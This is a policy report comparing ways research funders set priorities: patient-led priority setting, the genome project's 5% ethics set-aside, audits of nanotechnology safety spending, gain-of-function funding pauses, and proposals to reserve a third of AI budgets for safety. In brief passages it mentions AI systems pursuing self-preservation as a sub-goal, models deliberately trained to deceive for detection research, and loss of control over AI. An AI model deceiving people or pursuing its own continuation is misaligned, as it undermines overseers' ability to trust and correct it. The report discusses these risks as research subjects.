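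Field found that people who knew least about AI safety tended to worry least, and concluded that the discipline should explain its basic concepts better. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Better explanations might increase concern, but the correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

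O'Brien and colleagues note that a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts had a 15% response rate. According to Field, roughly 40% of its respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. In all three surveys, at least 85% of those invited did not answer, and people with strong opinions may have been more willing to reply. The answers also become outdated quickly. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about, but rapid progress since then has probably changed some minds.

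Neither Field nor O'Brien and colleagues asked people to choose between, say, $10 million for tests of deception and $10 million for crop forecasts. A CHNRI exercise could include both projects in one list, but its managers would first have to choose criteria that suit both.

### What patients ask for

Researchers can also overlook questions that matter to patients. In 2000, Tallon and colleagues reported that most published studies of treatments for knee arthritis were about drugs, while patients and clinicians wanted better research on physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping. This finding helped inspire the James Lind Alliance, which began in 2004 and is now part of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, according to *Commentary on Patient Advocacy and Research Priorities in Olfactory and Gustatory Disorders*.

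The alliance brings together patients, carers and clinicians concerned with one condition. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) explains how they agree on a top ten. People first submit questions they would like research to answer through an open survey. Staff combine similar questions and remove any that a reliable, recent review of the evidence has already answered. A public vote then reduces the list to 30 or fewer.

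The final choice takes place at a workshop, where small groups of patients, carers and clinicians discuss and rank the questions in up to three rounds. Some people change groups between rounds, and neutral facilitators try to keep doctors from dominating. After each round the organisers combine the groups' rankings, and at the end everyone meets to agree on the ten. CHNRI keeps its experts apart so that they can't sway each other, whereas the alliance wants a patient's account of living with a disease to change a doctor's mind. The drawback is that a persuasive speaker may also change minds.

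Crowe and colleagues compared the priorities of the first 14 partnerships with random samples of trials that recruited patients in Britain. These are the figures from their later correction:

| Type of treatment | Patients' and clinicians' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biological treatments | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnosis | 23% | 31% | 11% |
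| Education, exercise, psychological therapy, diet, social care and other | 59% | 32% | 3% |

The result for commercial trials is unsurprising, because companies test what they can sell. The non-commercial trials are better evidence of a mismatch. Public and charitable funders don't need a product to sell, yet they tested drugs twice as often as the partnerships asked for them. Some of that gap may come from the choice of diseases. The partnerships covered only 14 conditions, including eczema and tinnitus, while the trials could concern any disease. Drug trials are also usually easier to design than trials of therapy or care.

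The process has changed some research. The asthma partnership gave high priority to breathing exercises, and a randomised trial followed. A leading lung researcher said the exercises would otherwise never have been identified as a subject with so much support. The alliance has now supported more than 150 partnerships, according to *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*.

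Funders can also broaden research by choosing the questions themselves. Crowe and colleagues describe an earlier study of British trials funded between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and charities mostly responded to researchers' own proposals, and their trials mainly concerned drugs, cancer and heart disease. Government health departments more often chose a question before asking for proposals, and funded a much wider range of trials. This suggests that AI funders who wait for good proposals may reinforce researchers' existing preferences.

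### Who would take the patients' place?

Humanity AI's rule that communities must lead projects is similar to the alliance's approach, but Humanity AI has no step for affected people and professionals to agree on a joint list, or for removing questions that researchers have already answered. An AI partnership on hospital software could include patients, nurses and the staff who run the software. It would need people with different interests, since a hospital manager may want lower costs while a patient wants more care.

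The method is harder to apply to future risks because nobody has lived through a permanent loss of control over AI. Security staff at Hugging Face could suggest practical questions about stopping an attack by hundreds of agents, and doctors could do the same for an engineered epidemic. For unprecedented disasters, a funder would still have to rely mainly on the researchers who study them, many of whom would be applying for the money.

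## Genomics, nanotechnology and pathogen research: reserving money for risk and stopping grants

A government can address a technology's risks without ranking every research project. It can reserve part of a research budget for studying those risks, or refuse to fund work it considers too dangerous. The United States reserved money in genomics and has twice stopped grants in pathogen research. In nanotechnology, it relied on its agencies to pay for safety research and report how much they spent.

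### The genome project's 5%

The Human Genome Project mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. In October 1988 James Watson, its first director at the NIH, announced that part of the budget would pay for research on the project's effects on society. Employers and insurers might discriminate against people with genetic risks, and the history of eugenics, including forced sterilisation in America, gave the public good reason to worry. Researchers call the resulting programme ELSI, for "ethical, legal and social implications".

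The Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) programme's share of the NIH genome budget started at 3% and rose to 5% in 1991 (Dolan, Lee and Cho, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, 2022). The Department of Energy, the NIH's partner, set aside 3% after Al Gore, then a senator, challenged one of its officials at a hearing. In 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum at the NIH. The programme's budget grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.53 million in 2023, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute, which now runs it (*Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program*, 2024).

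Reserving a fixed percentage for ELSI research is a rule that is easy to check, and ethics proposals don't have to compete with sequencing projects for money. But the amount depends on the science budget rather than on how much ELSI research is needed. If cheaper sequencing halved the institute's budget while genetic tests reached every clinic, ELSI researchers would have more to study and half the money.

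Even 5% would be a lot for public research on AI's risks. Five percent of the £397 million that UKRI plans to spend on AI research in 2029–30 would be about £20 million, more than BRAID has to spend over six years.

### What ELSI researchers achieved

The institute credits ELSI research with helping to bring about a 2008 law against genetic discrimination, NIH rules on sharing genomic data, and the Supreme Court's 2013 decision that nobody can patent naturally occurring genes. Many other people worked for these results, so it is hard to say how much the programme added. The programme's director, Jean McEwen, was more modest in *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment* (Benowitz, 2014). She thought ELSI had most influenced how scientists conduct genomics, for instance how they obtain consent and label populations in studies of genetic variation.

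The programme also created a field of research. Dolan and colleagues say there was almost no literature on the social effects of a new technology before the programme began. By 2025 it had funded more than 600 projects. Benowitz worked for the institute and Dolan for a centre it funds, so these assessments come from people close to the programme, but the field clearly exists.

### Did it influence the science or accompany it?

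Critics doubted from the start that ELSI could change the genome project itself. Hanna (1995), in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program*, called ELSI a possible "missed opportunity" because it had no authority over policy and no clear way to get findings to those who did. Grantees mostly wrote for academic journals. Hanna found only one grant, of $100,000, that directly concerned the project's effects on science, such as ties between academics and industry. The programme's advisers had assumed that other staff were handling commercial questions. A dispute over gene patents later contributed to Watson's resignation.

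Watson's motives are unclear. He said publicly that the problems were real and deserved "real money". But *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as saying of ELSI, "It kept us from being attacked". Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the programme's working group, reported that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done".

Andrews resigned in 1996, after Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. She accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and positions. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy needed limits because it was not a free-standing commission. Andrews's temporary replacement, the sociologist Troy Duster, wanted the group to be independent and asked why the split should be 95:5 and not "50:50". After an outside review the group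 dissolved, and later advisory bodies had narrower tasks.

Philip Kitcher, the philosopher who defended fair shares for diseases, thought ELSI paid too much attention to the consequences of genome research and too little to steering it. He also objected that a programme inside the genome project could not be truly independent. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* accepts much of this criticism but still proposes reserving 5% of funding for research on altering the climate for ethics research, provided that the ethics researchers are independent.

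ELSI researchers seem to have influenced the rules around genomics much more than the choice of what to sequence. That influence is still valuable, since a person who keeps a job because of the 2008 law benefits whether or not the sequencing changed. Dolan and colleagues argue that national policy should come from bodies outside the NIH, and that funders should say who will take research findings to policymakers. For example, an AI agency could name the regulator that will receive a study of biased hiring software and require the regulator to respond.

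A legal minimum also offers some protection when governments change, although it guarantees only a sum of money and doesn't specify which questions researchers may use it to study. British ministers and American officials narrowed the remits of AI programmes in 2025 without new laws. ELSI still had its money in 2026, and the institute planned to renew its main calls with only minor changes (NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026)). But it had lost its communications staff and could not update its website. According to NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026), advisers urged it to tell researchers that it still valued their work, and universities were unsure what research on health disparities the government would accept.

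### Nanotechnology: more money, but for what?

Nanotechnology involves materials so small that they can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, including inside the body. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) has coordinated American research on them since 2001. Bergeson and Hutton's *NNCO Releases NNI Supplement to President Biden's 2025 Budget* puts its total funding at over $45 billion.

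The initiative reports how much of its money goes to environmental, health and safety research. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, checked the figures for 2006. It found that 22 of the 119 projects reported as safety research, with about a fifth of the money, did not focus on whether nanotechnology poses a risk. Many explored how to use nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. Developing a filter that removes arsenic from water, for example, doesn't show whether the filter's particles harm fish.

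The auditors blamed the reporting system and a lack of guidance, and did not accuse agencies of cheating. They recommended clearer instructions, but nobody issued any, so GAO later closed the recommendation. In its next audit, GAO found the same problem in 18% of the 2010 projects it reviewed. The New Haven Independent reported that these 43 projects were worth about $15 million.

| Year | Reported safety money | Reported share of nanotechnology funding | Share without the doubtful projects |
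|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $37.7 million | 3% | about 2.3% |
| 2010 | $90 million | about 5% | about 4% |

Even without the doubtful projects, safety money rose from about $30 million to $75 million in four years, so mislabelling does not explain the growth. For the 2016 budget, the National Nanotechnology Initiative put dedicated safety research at 7%, or more than 10% if related work from other programmes was included. Whether it met a 10% target would have depended on which figure was used.

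In 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the initiative's strategy for safety research. The council judged it against a list of what such a strategy needs, including an assessment of existing knowledge, goals, a road map, resources and accountability (National Academies). Its report was generally negative and called the plan insufficient, according to AIP's *Nano Safety Research Plan Questioned* (2008). The initiative's officials thanked the council but asked it to correct factual errors (National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review*, 2009).

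A funder needs such a plan because a share measures only how much research is done. Suppose agencies paid for 20 studies on one kind of particle and none on the particles in a popular sunscreen. All 20 would properly count as safety research, yet nobody would know whether the sunscreen was safe. Similarly, if the AI safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count doubled in number and the mix of topics stayed the same, there would be 761 more on interpretability and only one more on biological risks.

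### Stopping grants for pathogen research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Supporters expect it to help scientists develop vaccines and predict how viruses evolve, while critics fear an accident or misuse. In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for some of this research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses so that advisers could weigh the risks and benefits. The NIH later exempted some of the projects it had stopped.

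The pause lasted just over three years, until the government replaced it with case-by-case review in December 2017. Before the NIH could fund a project likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen, a panel at its parent department had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. A 2024 policy combined this review with older rules on research that people could misuse.

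In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than 14 months. The policy, approved in July 2026, bans federal money for such research and for life-sciences research involving "countries of concern". NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that agencies had 90 days to create an independent review body and 120 days to publish guidance. Until both exist, all projects that the NIH flagged in 2025 remain on hold.

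The new policy also changes how officials identify dangerous work. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new one considers the possible consequences of the research. Scientists can check a list quickly, but it may omit a new danger. Judging consequences covers more cases and leaves more room for disagreement.

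The American Society for Microbiology warns that the restrictions could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Other specialists make the same argument in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). The health department's preparedness office replies that the ban covers only work whose risks outweigh its benefits, and leaves scientists free to develop vaccines and other medical defences (ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). The policy's effect will depend largely on how reviewers treat borderline projects, which its text can't settle.

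AI research has a similar problem. Some safety researchers deliberately train a model to deceive people to learn how to detect deception. A ban on funding "research that makes AI more deceptive" would stop them. A rule based on computing power would probably not affect them, because their models are often small, but it could miss a dangerous experiment on a small model. Case-by-case review could allow the safety research and catch dangerous experiments, if reviewers worked fast enough to keep up with the field.

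Under the 2026 policy, officials will monitor the use of AI in biology, including research done entirely on computers, but the policy doesn't ban such use, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

### A third of AI research budgets

The best-known proposal for AI research would reserve a far larger share than ELSI's 5%. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper's 25 authors include Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

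Their list of suitable work covers honesty, reliability in new situations, interpretability, reducing bias, tests for dangerous abilities, and defences against AI-assisted attacks. The proposal therefore fits both the immediate-harms and future-risks framings, and the authors say there is no need to choose between present and future risks. A company could still spend the whole third on just one of the two.

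They argue that larger models will not solve these problems automatically, and that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early. At the time, only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. These are good reasons to spend much more on safety, but they don't show why the share should be a third rather than 15% or 50%. They describe a third as comparable to spending on capabilities, which is true only if much of the other two-thirds goes to something else.

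Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to examine the size and timing of such a share. In the model, a company initially gives 50% of its computing power to making AI more capable, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe on this path. Raising safety's share to about 15% by reducing the customers' share lowers the chance to 58%. Safety would then have about 23% of the computing power used for research.

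Giving safety research more than a third of all computing power at first and reducing the share later lowers the chance to 51%, for the same total loss to customers. Early safety research helps more because its results protect people for longer. The probabilities are assumptions, so the model can't identify the right share, but it gives a reason to start with a large share instead of holding it constant.

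Spending heavily at the start would be difficult if too few people could do the work. Olson (2026) estimated in a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A company that had to multiply its safety budget several times in a year might not find enough good projects, and would be tempted to relabel existing work as safety work.

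### Reaching a third without any new work

Suppose a company spends $900 million a year on AI research, of which $45 million (5%) goes to tests for deception and other dangerous abilities. To reach a third it needs $300 million. Its managers look for existing projects that could count:

| Project | $ million | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for deception and dangerous abilities | 45 | Safety | Safety |
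| A chatbot that follows instructions better | 120 | Product | Safety (alignment) |
| A coding assistant that makes fewer mistakes | 75 | Product | Safety (robustness) |
| Software that detects bank fraud | 60 | Product | Safety (resilience) |
| Training larger models | 600 | Capability | Capability |

The safety share rises from 5% to 33%, although nobody has started or stopped a project. Each new label can be defended, because Bengio and colleagues' list includes robustness and defences against AI-assisted threats. Like the nanotechnology projects for cleaning up pollution, the fraud software uses a technology against a danger without studying the dangers of the technology itself. If an audit removed a fifth of the safety money, as in the nanotechnology figures for 2006, the share would still be 27%.

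The company could also shrink the total research budget. Relabelling only the chatbot would give it $165 million of "safety" research. If it also moved $405 million of model training into a separate infrastructure budget, the research budget would fall to $495 million, of which $165 million is exactly a third. Real spending figures can be too coarse to rule this out. Gan reports that at least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, but that figure combines research with internal use and free users, so outsiders can't tell from it how large a third of the research budget would be.

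Counting a company's publications is no substitute. *How much of AI labs research is safety* does this for several companies but warns that what they publish may not reflect their real priorities. The results also depend on definitions, as the conflicting counts of conference papers showed.

A stricter definition would help. NSF's rule against projects that mainly improve ordinary performance would probably disqualify the chatbot and the coding assistant. But too strict a rule could discourage companies from work that reduces harm and also sells. Funders could instead freeze the definitions, measure spending in a base year, and require it to grow from that level. The company above would then have to show $255 million of additional work.

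One proposal in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, aims to avoid the argument over labels. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 5% at first and 25% later, to research whose results and code they publish, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its products would pay the whole cost and give its rivals the benefit, so auditors would mainly have to check that it had published the work. However, a company might keep its best models and methods out of these experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the safety research less relevant to the systems people use.

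### Most of the money is private

The genome set-aside came from a public budget that Congress controlled, but *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that AI development takes place mainly in the private sector. If governments paid for a tenth of AI research, setting aside 5% of their budgets would reserve only 0.5% of the field's money. Even setting aside a third would reserve just over 3%.

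Bengio and colleagues tried to close this gap by addressing companies directly, but their request has no legal force. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Less than a year later, it dissolved the team responsible for that research. A law could impose a minimum, but legislators would need a definition of safety research that holds up against companies' lawyers.

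Funding pauses have the same limit. The 2014 pause could stop only research that depended on federal money. The 2026 policy may reach further because it sets requirements for institutions that receive federal life-sciences funding, and privately funded scientists may also face new reporting rules. A university with hundreds of federal grants has a strong reason to comply, but an AI company funded by investors and customers has much less to lose.

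In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months. It could not withhold money from them, and they carried on. If the US government had frozen its AI grants instead, it would have stopped university researchers, including some who study safety, while the companies with the most capable models continued.
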